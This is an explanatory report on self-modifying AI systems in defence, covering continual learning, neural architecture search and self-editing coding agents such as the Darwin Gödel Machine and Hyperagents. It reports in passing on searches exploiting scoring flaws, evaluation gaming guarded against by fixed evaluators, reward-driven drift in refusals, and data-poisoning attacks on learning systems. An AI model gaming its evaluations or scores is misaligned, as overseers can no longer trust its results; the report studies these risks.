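# AI systems that change their own design or behaviour: what has been demonstrated, and the safety problems in defence

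## How an AI system can change itself, and when

Artificial intelligence systems can change in two broad ways. A program may search for a better design for a system, usually before anyone uses it. Or the system may adjust itself while it works, as an autopilot does when it compensates for a damaged wing. Armed forces are interested in both, since a drone or radar that cannot adapt becomes less useful as soon as the opponent does something new. But a defence ministry approves a weapon based on trials, and if the system changes afterwards, commanders, testers and lawyers are left with evidence about an earlier version.

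### Train, freeze, test, deploy

Most current AI systems use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples instead of developers writing out every rule. The usual product is a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its architecture is how those layers and operations are arranged and connected. Its weights are the numbers within that architecture that training sets. A March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the most familiar training procedure. The learning algorithm works through labelled examples, a cost function measures the gap between the model's output and the expected one, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model more accurate. In reinforcement learning, the model instead practises in an environment, and rewards and penalties replace the labels.

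Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). A frozen model still computes with its weights but no longer changes them, however many people use it. To update the model, the developer collects feedback, trains a new version separately, and tests that version before releasing it.

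Freezing is the default because users then receive the same model that evaluators tested, and the findings hold until the next version. Each version number identifies one fixed model, so after an accident investigators can run the model that was in use. Civil aviation rules may soon require this practice. EASA proposed a set of requirements for AI in November 2025, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes the agency's account of them, which rules out learning during operations in certified environments and allows model updates only through controlled and documented changes.

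A system that stops learning after training becomes outdated. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that finished training in January. It has no information about software libraries released in March, and it repeats the same mistake on a customer's code even after a hundred corrections. A military system would likewise lack information about enemy radars introduced after its training, which is a clear reason to let it learn in service.

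### What can change, and when

"Frozen" is also a narrower promise than it sounds, because it covers the weights and nothing else. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, survey agents, which are systems that use a language model or something like it to take actions towards a goal. They write an agent's configuration at time *t* as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

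θ stands for the model's weights and Σ for its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. An agent's behaviour depends on both, so changes to the scaffold can alter how it acts even when its weights are frozen.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers stored memory less worrying than changes to a model's weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. This argument is sound for repair but less reassuring for testing, since an agent with six months of accumulated notes may not act as it did when evaluators tested it without any.

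In a vehicle, the control law can also change. This is the rule that turns sensor readings and commands into movements of the controls. Its parameters set, for instance, how far an aircraft's elevator moves for each degree the nose is off target. An adaptive controller changes these parameters while the vehicle is operating.

When a system changes matters as much as which part of it changes. Changes made in the laboratory happen before the system is approved. Those made between missions happen after approval, but while the system is not in use and people are available to check the result. A change made during use may take effect before anyone has seen it.

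| What changes | In the laboratory | Between missions | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A search program tries out many network layouts | A software update installs a network with a new layout | – |
| Weights | Ordinary training | Engineers retrain an image classifier on recent footage | A spam filter learns from mail as it arrives |
| Control-law parameters | Engineers tune an autopilot in a simulator | Technicians load new settings after a test flight | An adaptive controller compensates for a jammed rudder |
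| Scaffold code | A coding agent edits its own program and keeps the edits that score well | Maintainers install a tool that the agent wrote on its last task | An agent rewrites its own instructions halfway through a job |
| Memory | – | Operators correct or clear the stored notes | An assistant saves a user's preferences and looks them up later |

The architecture row has a gap because a new architecture usually has to be trained from scratch, which takes more data and computing power than a vehicle carries. The memory row has one because memory is defined here as what a system stores in service.

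People do much of the work in the middle column, so "changes itself" is a loose description there. Ren and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts a change as self-improvement only if the signal behind it comes from the agent's own activity and the change outlasts the task. Working notes that the agent discards at the end of a job do not qualify. That definition is sensible for research, but a test authority may want a wider one. A flight controller that resets itself after landing would not meet the definition, but it may still have flown for an hour with settings that no one had tried.

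### Fixed rules and changing rules

Many machines behave differently from hour to hour even though their rules stay the same. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 will do the same next winter. Its output varies because the room temperature does, so a tester can learn its full behaviour by trying one temperature after another. Many autopilots work the same way on a larger scale. They look up their settings by speed and altitude in a table that engineers complete before the first flight.

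When engineers retrain an image classifier on new photographs, its weights change, so it may label the same picture of a lorry differently afterwards, but the training procedure stays the same. An agent that edits its own code can go further, because its edits may change the procedure by which it makes and judges later edits. Ren and colleagues use this distinction to class early programs that improved with practice, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959, as learning systems rather than self-improving ones, because their learning algorithms stayed fixed.

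The distinction matters when approving such a system, because engineers can study a fixed learning procedure in advance and perhaps limit how far it can change the parameters. If the system can also revise the procedure, the analysis used for approval may describe a procedure that the system has since replaced.

### Propose, score, keep or reject

Whichever part of a system changes, and whenever it changes, something has to decide whether the change was an improvement. Usually a program proposes a change, a test scores the changed system, and a rule keeps or discards the change. The loop then repeats from whichever version was kept. For example, an agent might propose an edit to its file-search tool, attempt a set of programming problems with the new tool, and keep the edit if it solves more of them than before. For the image classifier, the proposed change is a retrained set of weights,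 the score is accuracy on photographs that the engineers held back from training, and the engineers decide which version goes into service. The plain thermostat has no such loop, but a thermostat that shifts its switching point each time somebody overrides it has a crude one, in which each override counts as a bad score.

Ren and colleagues compress the loop into an update rule, here in slightly shortened notation:

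Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; E)

E is the evidence the agent produces as it runs, such as results, criticisms and proposed edits. U is the mechanism that turns this evidence and the record of earlier versions into the next version.

In some systems the three steps merge. An adaptive controller typically converts its current error straight into new settings many times a second, with no pause in which a person could refuse a change. Ordinary training is somewhat similar, since the weights shift by very small amounts and the developer accepts or rejects only the finished model. A useful question about any particular system is therefore where in the process the "keep" step happens, and who or what performs it.

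"Better" here means a higher score under a particular rule on particular data. In a hypothetical case from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the coding assistant keeps learning from its users, and the scoring rule rewards their satisfaction. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant refuses less and less and its score rises, though nobody attacked it or decided that it should refuse less.

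The data can mislead a system as much as the rule can. For example, an aerial classifier might retrain on corrections from crews who correct only the objects it has marked. The vehicles it overlooks would never enter the data, and its score could rise for months while it kept overlooking them. An older example is EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism that Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, report that its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

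### From Good to the Gödel machine

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual task would also surpass people at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He gave no algorithm. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described one on paper that relies on proof instead of a trial score. The machine's starting software contains an ordinary problem-solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, what is known of the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now yields more utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine switches only when the proof is complete, and the new code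 may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Because the value of leaving the software as it is includes the value of whatever the searcher might find later, the machine does not accept a small gain at the expense of a larger one. The limits, which Schmidhuber states, are severe. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, so the machine must pass over real improvements that cannot be proved. With limited time and storage, it must also pass over those whose proofs take too long to find. The guarantee also holds only if the axioms about the environment are accurate, and nobody knows how to write such axioms for a battlefield. The self-modifying agents built since then use test scores instead of proofs.

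### Shift, forgetting and poisoning

Distribution shift occurs when a system in use receives data unlike its training data, because the season, the place, the sensor or the enemy has changed. It affects frozen models too, and it is the main reason for wanting a system to learn in service. However, updating a model to handle shift also carries a risk. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates as well as to changes in operating context and data quality.

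Part of that risk is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to overwrite what it learned before when it learns something new. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, and nothing protects it from later updates. A classifier that learns to recognise a new vehicle might likewise get worse at recognising an ambulance, and testing only the new skill would not reveal this.

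In data poisoning, an adversary deliberately inserts or alters some of the examples from which a system learns. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, that such attacks are difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. In all their real-world cases, the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn after release. Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, where it learned from users' messages, and withdrew it less than 24 hours later. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Someone also submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to the malware-checking service VirusTotal, which then misclassified the ransomware.

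### Why defence makes it harder

A spam filter receives real spam every minute, but a system built for use against a well-armed state may spend its whole service life on exercises and patrols. Its training data would then come from peacetime, and it would get its first realistic data only in combat. Engineers can simulate combat conditions, but the simulator reflects what they already believe about the enemy, so any errors in those beliefs also distort the system's scores in simulation.

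An enemy who works out how a sensor adapts can also change tactics or send it signals that make it learn the wrong things. Vassilev and colleagues describe the attacker's need for some control over training as an obstacle, but this obstacle is much lower when a system learns from an enemy's transmissions, because the enemy then supplies part of the training data.

Secrecy makes military systems harder to check. Few people outside a classified programme can examine a jammer, whereas anyone can probe a public chatbot and publish what they find. Even inside the armed forces, the unit that records a fault may lack permission to send the recording to the contractor who could trace the cause. States also hide their most important radars and weapons from one another, so the examples a learning system most needs tend to be the scarcest.

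The improvement loop depends on failed trials. In a laboratory, a failed trial uses some computing time, but when a weapon learns in use, each trial is a real action that can kill people. Ren and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2011 by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who warned of fatal errors when self-modifying agents take irreversible actions. A developer who finds that an update made a spam filter worse can restore last week's version and release the mail it wrongly held. A weapon's earlier version can also be restored, provided that someone has kept it and noticed the fault in time, but any deaths the faulty version caused can't be undone.

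## Neural architecture search: programs that design neural networks

Developers normally choose a neural network's architecture in the laboratory, and for most of the field's history they did so by hand. In neural architecture search, a program does part of this work by searching for the architecture that scores best on a chosen measure. A person still starts the search and decides what to do with the result.

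A search has three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the program may consider, such as all ten-layer networks in which each layer is one of five types. The search strategy is the rule for choosing what to try next. The performance estimate is the method for scoring a candidate. The most reliable method, which is also the slowest, is to train the candidate fully and then measure its accuracy on data not used in training.

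### One problem inside another

Scoring is slow because an architecture has no useful accuracy until it has trained weights. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, write the task as two nested problems:

choose α to minimise Lᵥₐₗ(w*(α), α)

where w*(α) is the w that minimises Lₜᵣₐᵢₙ(w, α)

Here α is the architecture, w its weights, and L the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The inner problem is ordinary training. The outer problem is comparing trained architectures on validation data, which developers keep out of training. They use a third set, the test data, only for the final measurement.

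Tuning the architecture and the weights on separate data matters a good deal. When Liu and colleagues let their program tune the two in turn on the pooled training and validation data, the resulting network misclassified 4.16% of test images, compared with 3.29% for the best of a small random sample of networks from the same search space. They suspect that the tuned architecture was fitted to peculiarities of the training examples.

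Solving the outer problem by brute force is impractical even for small networks. Ten layers with five options each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, designs. If each design takes an hour to train on one graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most AI training, trying them all takes about 1,115 GPU-years. An eleventh layer multiplies the total training time by five. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes this exponential growth with depth.

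### From 800 GPUs to one

The first well-known method was to train a small fraction of the possible designs and use their scores to decide where to look next. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes a system built at Google in which a small network, called the controller, generates a design one choice at a time, starting with the height, width and number of the first layer's filters and continuing through the layers. The program builds the designed network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. It then measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 others. The controller's reward is the cube of that accuracy, which widens the differences among the best designs.

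The controller's weights then shift so that choices behind high-scoring designs become more probable. For a batch of m designs, the direction of the shift is

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) · (Rₖ − b)

where aₜ is the t-th choice in design k, Rₖ is that design's reward, and b is a running average of earlier results. A design that beats the average makes its own choices more likely next time, and one that falls short makes them less likely.

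Zoph and Le trained 12,800 designs this way, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives the duration as two weeks, which comes to about 31 GPU-years, more computing than most laboratories could pay for. The best design from the search had a test error of 4.47%. The researchers then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. This roughly matched DenseNet, a network designed by people, which had an error of 3.74% in one version and 3.46% in another.

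Later methods reduced the number of possible designs by searching only for a cell, a small block of operations that the final network repeats many times. Researchers could find a good cell in a small network and reuse it in a large one. Reinforcement learning still took 2,000 GPU-days to find the cell known as NASNet-A.

Evolutionary search replaces the controller with a population of designs. The program trains a set of random designs, samples a few, and copies the best of them with one random change, such as a different operation on one connection. It trains the copy, adds it to the population and, in the variant that produced the AmoebaNet cells, removes the oldest member. Good features spread because designs that have them are copied more often. Evolution did not reduce the computation needed. The search for AmoebaNet-A took 3,150 GPU-days because each candidate still had to be trained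 from scratch.

Weight sharing removed the need to train each candidate separately. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate, which *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) describes as the one-shot model. To score a candidate, the program switches on the relevant part of the network and uses the weights already there. ENAS, the system that made the method popular, finished a search in half a GPU-day. The scores are less reliable because the shared weights are a compromise among many designs, and a candidate that does well with them may not do best with its own weights.

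DARTS goes further and turns the choice of operation into a quantity that training can adjust. Where a cell must use one operation out of several, DARTS runs all of them and adds up the results in proportions set by adjustable numbers, the α of the nested problem. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, the formula (each operation's share is e to the power of its α, divided by the sum over all of them) gives shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Because a small change in α now makes a small change in the loss, the program can compute which way to move α, just as it does for weights. The search then repeats two steps:

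1. Adjust α to lower the validation loss.
2. Adjust w to lower the training loss.

Strictly, step 1 needs fully trained weights for every value of α. Liu and colleagues instead use the weights that one more training step would give, w − ξ∇Lₜᵣₐᵢₙ(w, α), where ξ is the size of the step. They know of no proof that the procedure converges, but it did converge in practice. When the search ends, the program keeps the strongest operations, discards the other operations and all the weights, and trains the finished network from scratch. The search space contained about 10¹⁸ architectures, and one search took a day on one GPU.

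They also retrained several rivals' cells in their own set-up, which makes the results on CIFAR-10 fairly comparable:

| Cell | Search strategy | Search cost (GPU-days) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 2.83% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 3,150 | 3.12% |
| ENAS, best of 8 searches | Reinforcement learning with shared weights | 4 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, best of 4 searches | Continuous relaxation | 4 | 2.76% |
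| Best of 24 random designs | None | 4 | 3.29% |

The DARTS figure leaves out one GPU-day for choosing among the four cells and 1.5 GPU-days for training the chosen one. Even so, the computing time required had fallen several hundredfold in about two years.

### The trouble with random search

As the last row of the table shows, AmoebaNet-A beat the best of 24 random designs by only 0.17 percentage points but used nearly 800 times as much computing. Liu and colleagues concluded that much of the good performance comes from the search space. If people have already removed most of the bad designs from it, a clever search strategy can add little. However, Zoph and Le had compared their controller with random search in a different space and found that the controller's top designs were clearly better.

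Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, reviewed recent papers from the leading conferences to see whether such claims could be checked. They found no paper whose results an outsider could reproduce exactly. Where researchers had released code, they had left out the random seeds, the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices. Nearly all the papers reported only the best architecture, presumably from a single run. Li and Talwalkar also built a competing search method that picked architectures at random while sharing weights, and repeated its evaluation with several sets of seeds.

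Benchmark builders responded by training the architectures in a small search space in advance and publishing the results as a table. A search program can then look up a candidate's score instead of training it, so researchers can run rival strategies hundreds of times under the same conditions. However, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that these tables cover cells for image classification and that most later research stayed within that area. Newer collections are broader. NAS-Bench-360 includes fluid flow and heart signals, and Unseen NAS began as a competition in which the organisers judged entries on data the entrants could not see.

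### ASI-ARCH and the claim of 105 discoveries

All of these programs choose from options that people wrote. Language models can write network code directly, without a fixed set of options. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built ASI-ARCH, a system that does this using the same evolutionary pattern as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. They applied it to linear attention. In an ordinary language model, the attention mechanism compares every word with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention is a family of designs in which the computation grows only in proportion to the length. ASI-ARCH started from DeltaNet, a member of that family designed by people.

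One turn of the loop runs as follows. A language model in the role of researcher receives one parent design from the ten best so far, four more from the next forty, and notes drawn from about 100 published papers. It writes a new design as code, together with a reason for it. Other models check that the idea is new and the code sound. The system trains the network, returns any error messages to a debugging model, and stops runs that are suspiciously good or more than twice as slow as DeltaNet. An analysing model then compares the result with its near relatives and stores the lessons for later turns. The score that decides which designs survive is

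fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge]

The first two terms measure the design's improvement over DeltaNet, using a function σ that reduces the effect of large gains. The third is another language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance.

The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters (weights), and in 1,350 of them the network beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of those networks at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, which is still small for a language model. The whole programme took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

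"State of the art" has a narrow meaning here. In the team's own tests at 340 million parameters, the 105 designs beat Gated DeltaNet, a stronger relative of DeltaNet, by 0.27 to 2.48 points on an average of seven benchmarks. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best of five designs averaged 52.01 over 14 benchmarks, against 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor tested. These figures are the basis for the claim that the best design's gain over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's, but that gain was only 0.97 points. One of the five designs scored below Mamba2, and on six benchmarks that the search had never used, the five together averaged only 0.29 points above DeltaNet.

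Differences of this size may not reappear if the models are trained again. The comparison gives only one score per model, with no measure of spread, and a single benchmark can change the average substantially. Gated DeltaNet was ahead of DeltaNet at 340 million parameters but 0.58 points behind it at 1.3 billion, and most of that gap comes from one test of yes-or-no questions.

The team repeated the search twice with a different language model. The two runs reached similar best scores, which supports the claim that the search reliably improves its own score. But each run covered only 120 small networks, so neither tested the results at 1.3 billion parameters. Outsiders can check those results because the team released its code and all 105 designs.

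Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace the origin of each design's components. It attributed 51.7% to the human literature, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was only 6.6%. The successful designs mostly recombined well-established parts such as gates and convolutions. This is useful engineering, but it fits poorly with the paper's description of a shift from automated optimisation to automated innovation.

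### Agents and where they get stuck

If language models are good at recombining known parts, an older search method might improve on their best designs. Jeong and colleagues tested this with AgentNAS. A language model proposes complete networks until it stops improving, then divides its best design into slots and writes several alternative modules for each. A conventional evolutionary algorithm then searches combinations of these modules. The full system beat the published alternatives on 11 of 17 tasks, with at most 320 candidates per task, but the language model's first design alone did so on 10. Evolution reduced the error on one image task from 45.08% to 38.71%, but produced no improvement on two tasks. The main results come from one run per task, so Li and Talwalkar's criticism still applies.

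Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) examined the plateau in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. One agent worked as the sole researcher on an unusual image classifier for about ten weeks, running about 100 experiments in sequence and using about 2,400 GPU-hours. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 26.92 points to 96.59%. The first idea, adding a standard component that the starting design lacked, accounted for 21.41 of those points. Later in the first phase, only six of 29 consecutive experiments improved accuracy, by an average of 0.17 points each.

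The rule for keeping changes explains much of this. The agent kept an edit only if it beat the current best, which favoured small, safe edits over bold changes that needed several steps to improve the result. In the last phase, it repeatedly wrote that it should try something fundamentally different, then proposed another variation on the same block. After the first plateau, progress had resumed only when the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and let it change code more freely. They made several changes at once, so it is unclear which ones mattered.

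Safdar and Saadeldin also list nine human interventions. Claims of autonomy seldom come with such a record. One intervention was a list of five possible directions, and the agent later proposed adaptations of all five. Another was a reminder to retune the settings when the researchers moved to a harder set of images. The agent had carried over its old settings without comment, and several turned out to be wrong. For example, blending pairs of training images had hurt accuracy on the first set but helped on the second. An armed force that let such an agent redesign a classifier for a new theatre could likewise expect it not to flag which earlier findings no longer held.

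*From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) describes a language model that designs neural networks and is retrained on some of its own designs. Over 22 rounds, the model wrote small image networks, a program trained each for a single pass through the data, and the team fine-tuned the model on the novel ones that scored above 40%. Average accuracy after that single pass rose from 28.1% to 49.5%, and the process added 455 new architectures to the training material. Nobody trained the networks to completion, so their final quality is unknown. The share of the model's output that ran rose from 44% to a peak of 74.5%, then dropped to 41.8% in the last round. Khalid and colleagues think the model had probably specialised in high scores and become worse at writing working code.

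### Defence uses

Architecture search is probably most useful to militaries for recognising vehicles in radar images, classifying radio signals and running networks on drones' small processors. People designed most standard networks for photographs, which look unlike radar and radio data, and a drone's processor strictly limits a network's size and power use.

Civilian results give a rough idea of what to expect. On satellite data in NAS-Bench-360, AgentNAS had an error of 10.85%, against 12.51% for the best earlier method. The advantage is less clear on small processors. Liu and colleagues tested their cell on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a limit of 600 million multiply-and-add operations per image to represent a mobile phone. It misclassified 26.7% of images, compared with 29.4% for MobileNet and 26.3% for ShuffleNet, both designed by hand. ShuffleNet also needed slightly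 less computation.

All of these searches ran on research computers before anyone used the resulting networks. None of them is an example of a fielded system that searches for its own architecture while operating. Such a system could exist in secret, but the practical obstacles to running a search on board a vehicle are large. Even DARTS needs a day of GPU time to search and more to train the network it selects. It also needs labelled validation data, and a drone on patrol has nobody to label what it records.

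Redesigning the network between missions is more realistic, since a depot has the computers and the people to label the data. The result would be an ordinary frozen model, but testers would have to repeat all their trials because both the layout and the weights would be new.

### What the score leaves out

Testers would also have to check qualities that the search did not measure, because a network can get worse in these as its score rises, like the hypothetical coding assistant that refused less and less. The five large ASI-ARCH designs are a mild example. Memory use affected their fitness score only through the judging model's assessment of efficiency, and they need between 42% and 99% more memory than DeltaNet. They also process a prompt at little more than half DeltaNet's speed. These drawbacks would be a minor problem on a server but could rule the designs out for use on a drone.

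A search can also exploit mistakes in the score. Xu and colleagues discarded any design whose training loss fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because it probably had access to the words it was supposed to predict. When testing networks with 340 million parameters, they changed later words in a text and checked that this didn't affect how the network processed earlier ones. Both precautions are sensible, and they work because the team knew which kind of exploit to look for.

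King and Leleu (2026) tested robustness directly in *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks*. They searched for networks to run on optical chips, which calculate with light and suffer from physical noise. They simulated the noise and used handwritten digits as the task. In one comparison, they ran LLMatic, an earlier search program led by a language model, with the same language model but two different scores for selecting networks. Under the worst simulated noise, its best networks averaged 66.0% accuracy when it selected for accuracy without noise, and 91.8% when it selected for accuracy with the noise present.

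Shortcuts in scoring can mislead a search even more. To save time, many programs rank untrained networks with quick formulas whose scores tend to correlate with accuracy after training. King and Leleu tested 13 such formulas on 200 architectures. Under clean conditions, most tracked accuracy, but under the worst noise, nearly all tended to rank less accurate designs higher. The main cause was that the formulas gave high scores to designs with convolutional layers, which failed badly when signals leaked between neighbouring channels on the chip.

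The experiment simulated one unusual kind of hardware on an easy task, with random noise. An enemy would choose jamming and camouflage to exploit whatever the network handles worst, so the size of the effect on a military sensor is unknown. The experiment's remedy was to score networks under harsh conditions during the search. Networks selected under the worst noise also performed well in milder noise, but those selected under mild noise were not certain to cope with the worst. A defence laboratory could do the same with jamming, dust or a damaged sensor, as far as its simulator can reproduce them.

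## Coding agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Self-modifying coding agents edit their own scaffold, the software around the language model, while the model itself stays frozen, whereas architecture search redesigns only the neural network. Since a scaffold is ordinary software, an agent that writes good code might be able to write a better version of itself.

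Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Darwin Gödel Machine* with a system called the DGM. The DGM makes a change to its own code and then measures the result on programming tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove in advance that a change would help.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The first agent was deliberately simple. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic, and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. The researchers then ran 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent:

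1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
2. **Diagnose.** A separate reasoning model usually reads the record of one task that the parent failed, including the results of tests the parent never saw, and proposes a general improvement.
3. **Edit.** The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. **Score.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and about 50 more if it passes a threshold. The best agents on one benchmark go on to a total of 200.
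5. **Archive.** If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for the first step. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the share of tasks it solved, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solved only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to try the weaker one.

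The fifth step is also lenient. Unlike Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, the DGM keeps new versions that score worse than their parents, so it can recover from a drop in score. Among the ancestors of its best agent on one benchmark, the versions from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but later edits more than made up the loss.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults that users reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench tasks and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. Its score rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%, on the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which had played no part in selecting the agent. Part of the gain on the 50 search tasks was therefore specific to those tasks.

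The agents made sensible, conventional changes to their own code. They learned to view a file by line number and to replace specific text instead of rewriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The improvements carried over less consistently between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

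These scores are now of historical interest. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when it released an audit of the benchmark. Epoch AI and The Decoder report that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 often-failed problems OpenAI examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. A search that selects agents by such a score will sometimes discard a good agent because of a faulty test.

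Two comparison runs are more informative than the headline figures. In one, the starting agent made every edit, so improvements to the agents could not improve the editing. The best score on SWE-bench in that run was 39%. In the other, the program kept no archive and always edited the latest working version, and the best score was 23.3%.

### Hyperagents: making the editor editable

The diagnosis step limits the DGM because people wrote it by hand to improve coding ability, and no agent can change it. The design also depends on the tasks and the self-editing both being programming, so that an agent that gets better at one will probably get better at the other. An agent that learned to grade mathematics would not necessarily edit code any better.

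Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, kept the archive and the scoring but removed the fixed diagnosis. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The first meta agent received little more than the location of earlier results and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

The researchers used four kinds of task. Besides Polyglot, the agents predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, graded solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, and wrote reward functions, the scoring formulas from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The agents practised by writing reward functions for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

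On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly in line with the DGM. The next table gives the results for paper review and robot rewards on tasks the search had not used. Each figure is the median of five runs.

| System | Paper review (accuracy) | Robot rewards (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a diagnosis step rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
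| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing design by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from zero in paper review is less dramatic than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and guessing between acceptance and rejection would have been right about half the time. The full system's 95% interval (0.590 to 0.750) includes the score of the human-designed reviewer. The full system was also not significantly better than the DGM that the researchers had adapted by hand, although it saved them that work. It clearly beat the versions without a changeable meta agent or an archive.

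Zhang and colleagues then tested whether meta agents had learned something general about making improvements. They took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze the meta agents and gave them 50 rounds to produce a mathematics grader. The best graders reached a median accuracy of 0.630, whereas the starting meta agent's graders stayed at 0.0. Transferring only the meta agent produced a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent. Meta agents from the hand-adapted DGM produced no gain.

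Good record-keeping seems to have been the useful part of what carried over. The meta agents had created a log of scores and a memory for notes. In one note, the agent recorded that its 66th version accepted 94% of papers after an earlier correction had gone too far. The next revision set explicit grounds for rejection.

The head start didn't last. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting afresh reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. In another run, a hyperagent began with a mathematics grader designed by people and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions, but it identified 6 percentage points fewer of the fully correct ones than the old grader, which had identified 91.67%.

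The agents could not change the underlying language model, the evaluator, the task data or the number of rounds, and in the main experiments they could not change how the program chose parents. The researchers fixed these parts to make the runs safer and comparable and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. In a side experiment, they started with random parent selection and let the agents rewrite it. With this approach, the agents averaged 0.491 across paper review and robot rewards, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of the differences was significant.

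Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which they treat as a long-term aim. The transfer experiment is good evidence that an editing procedure can improve and remain useful on a new kind of task, but it doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

### Do failures direct the repairs?

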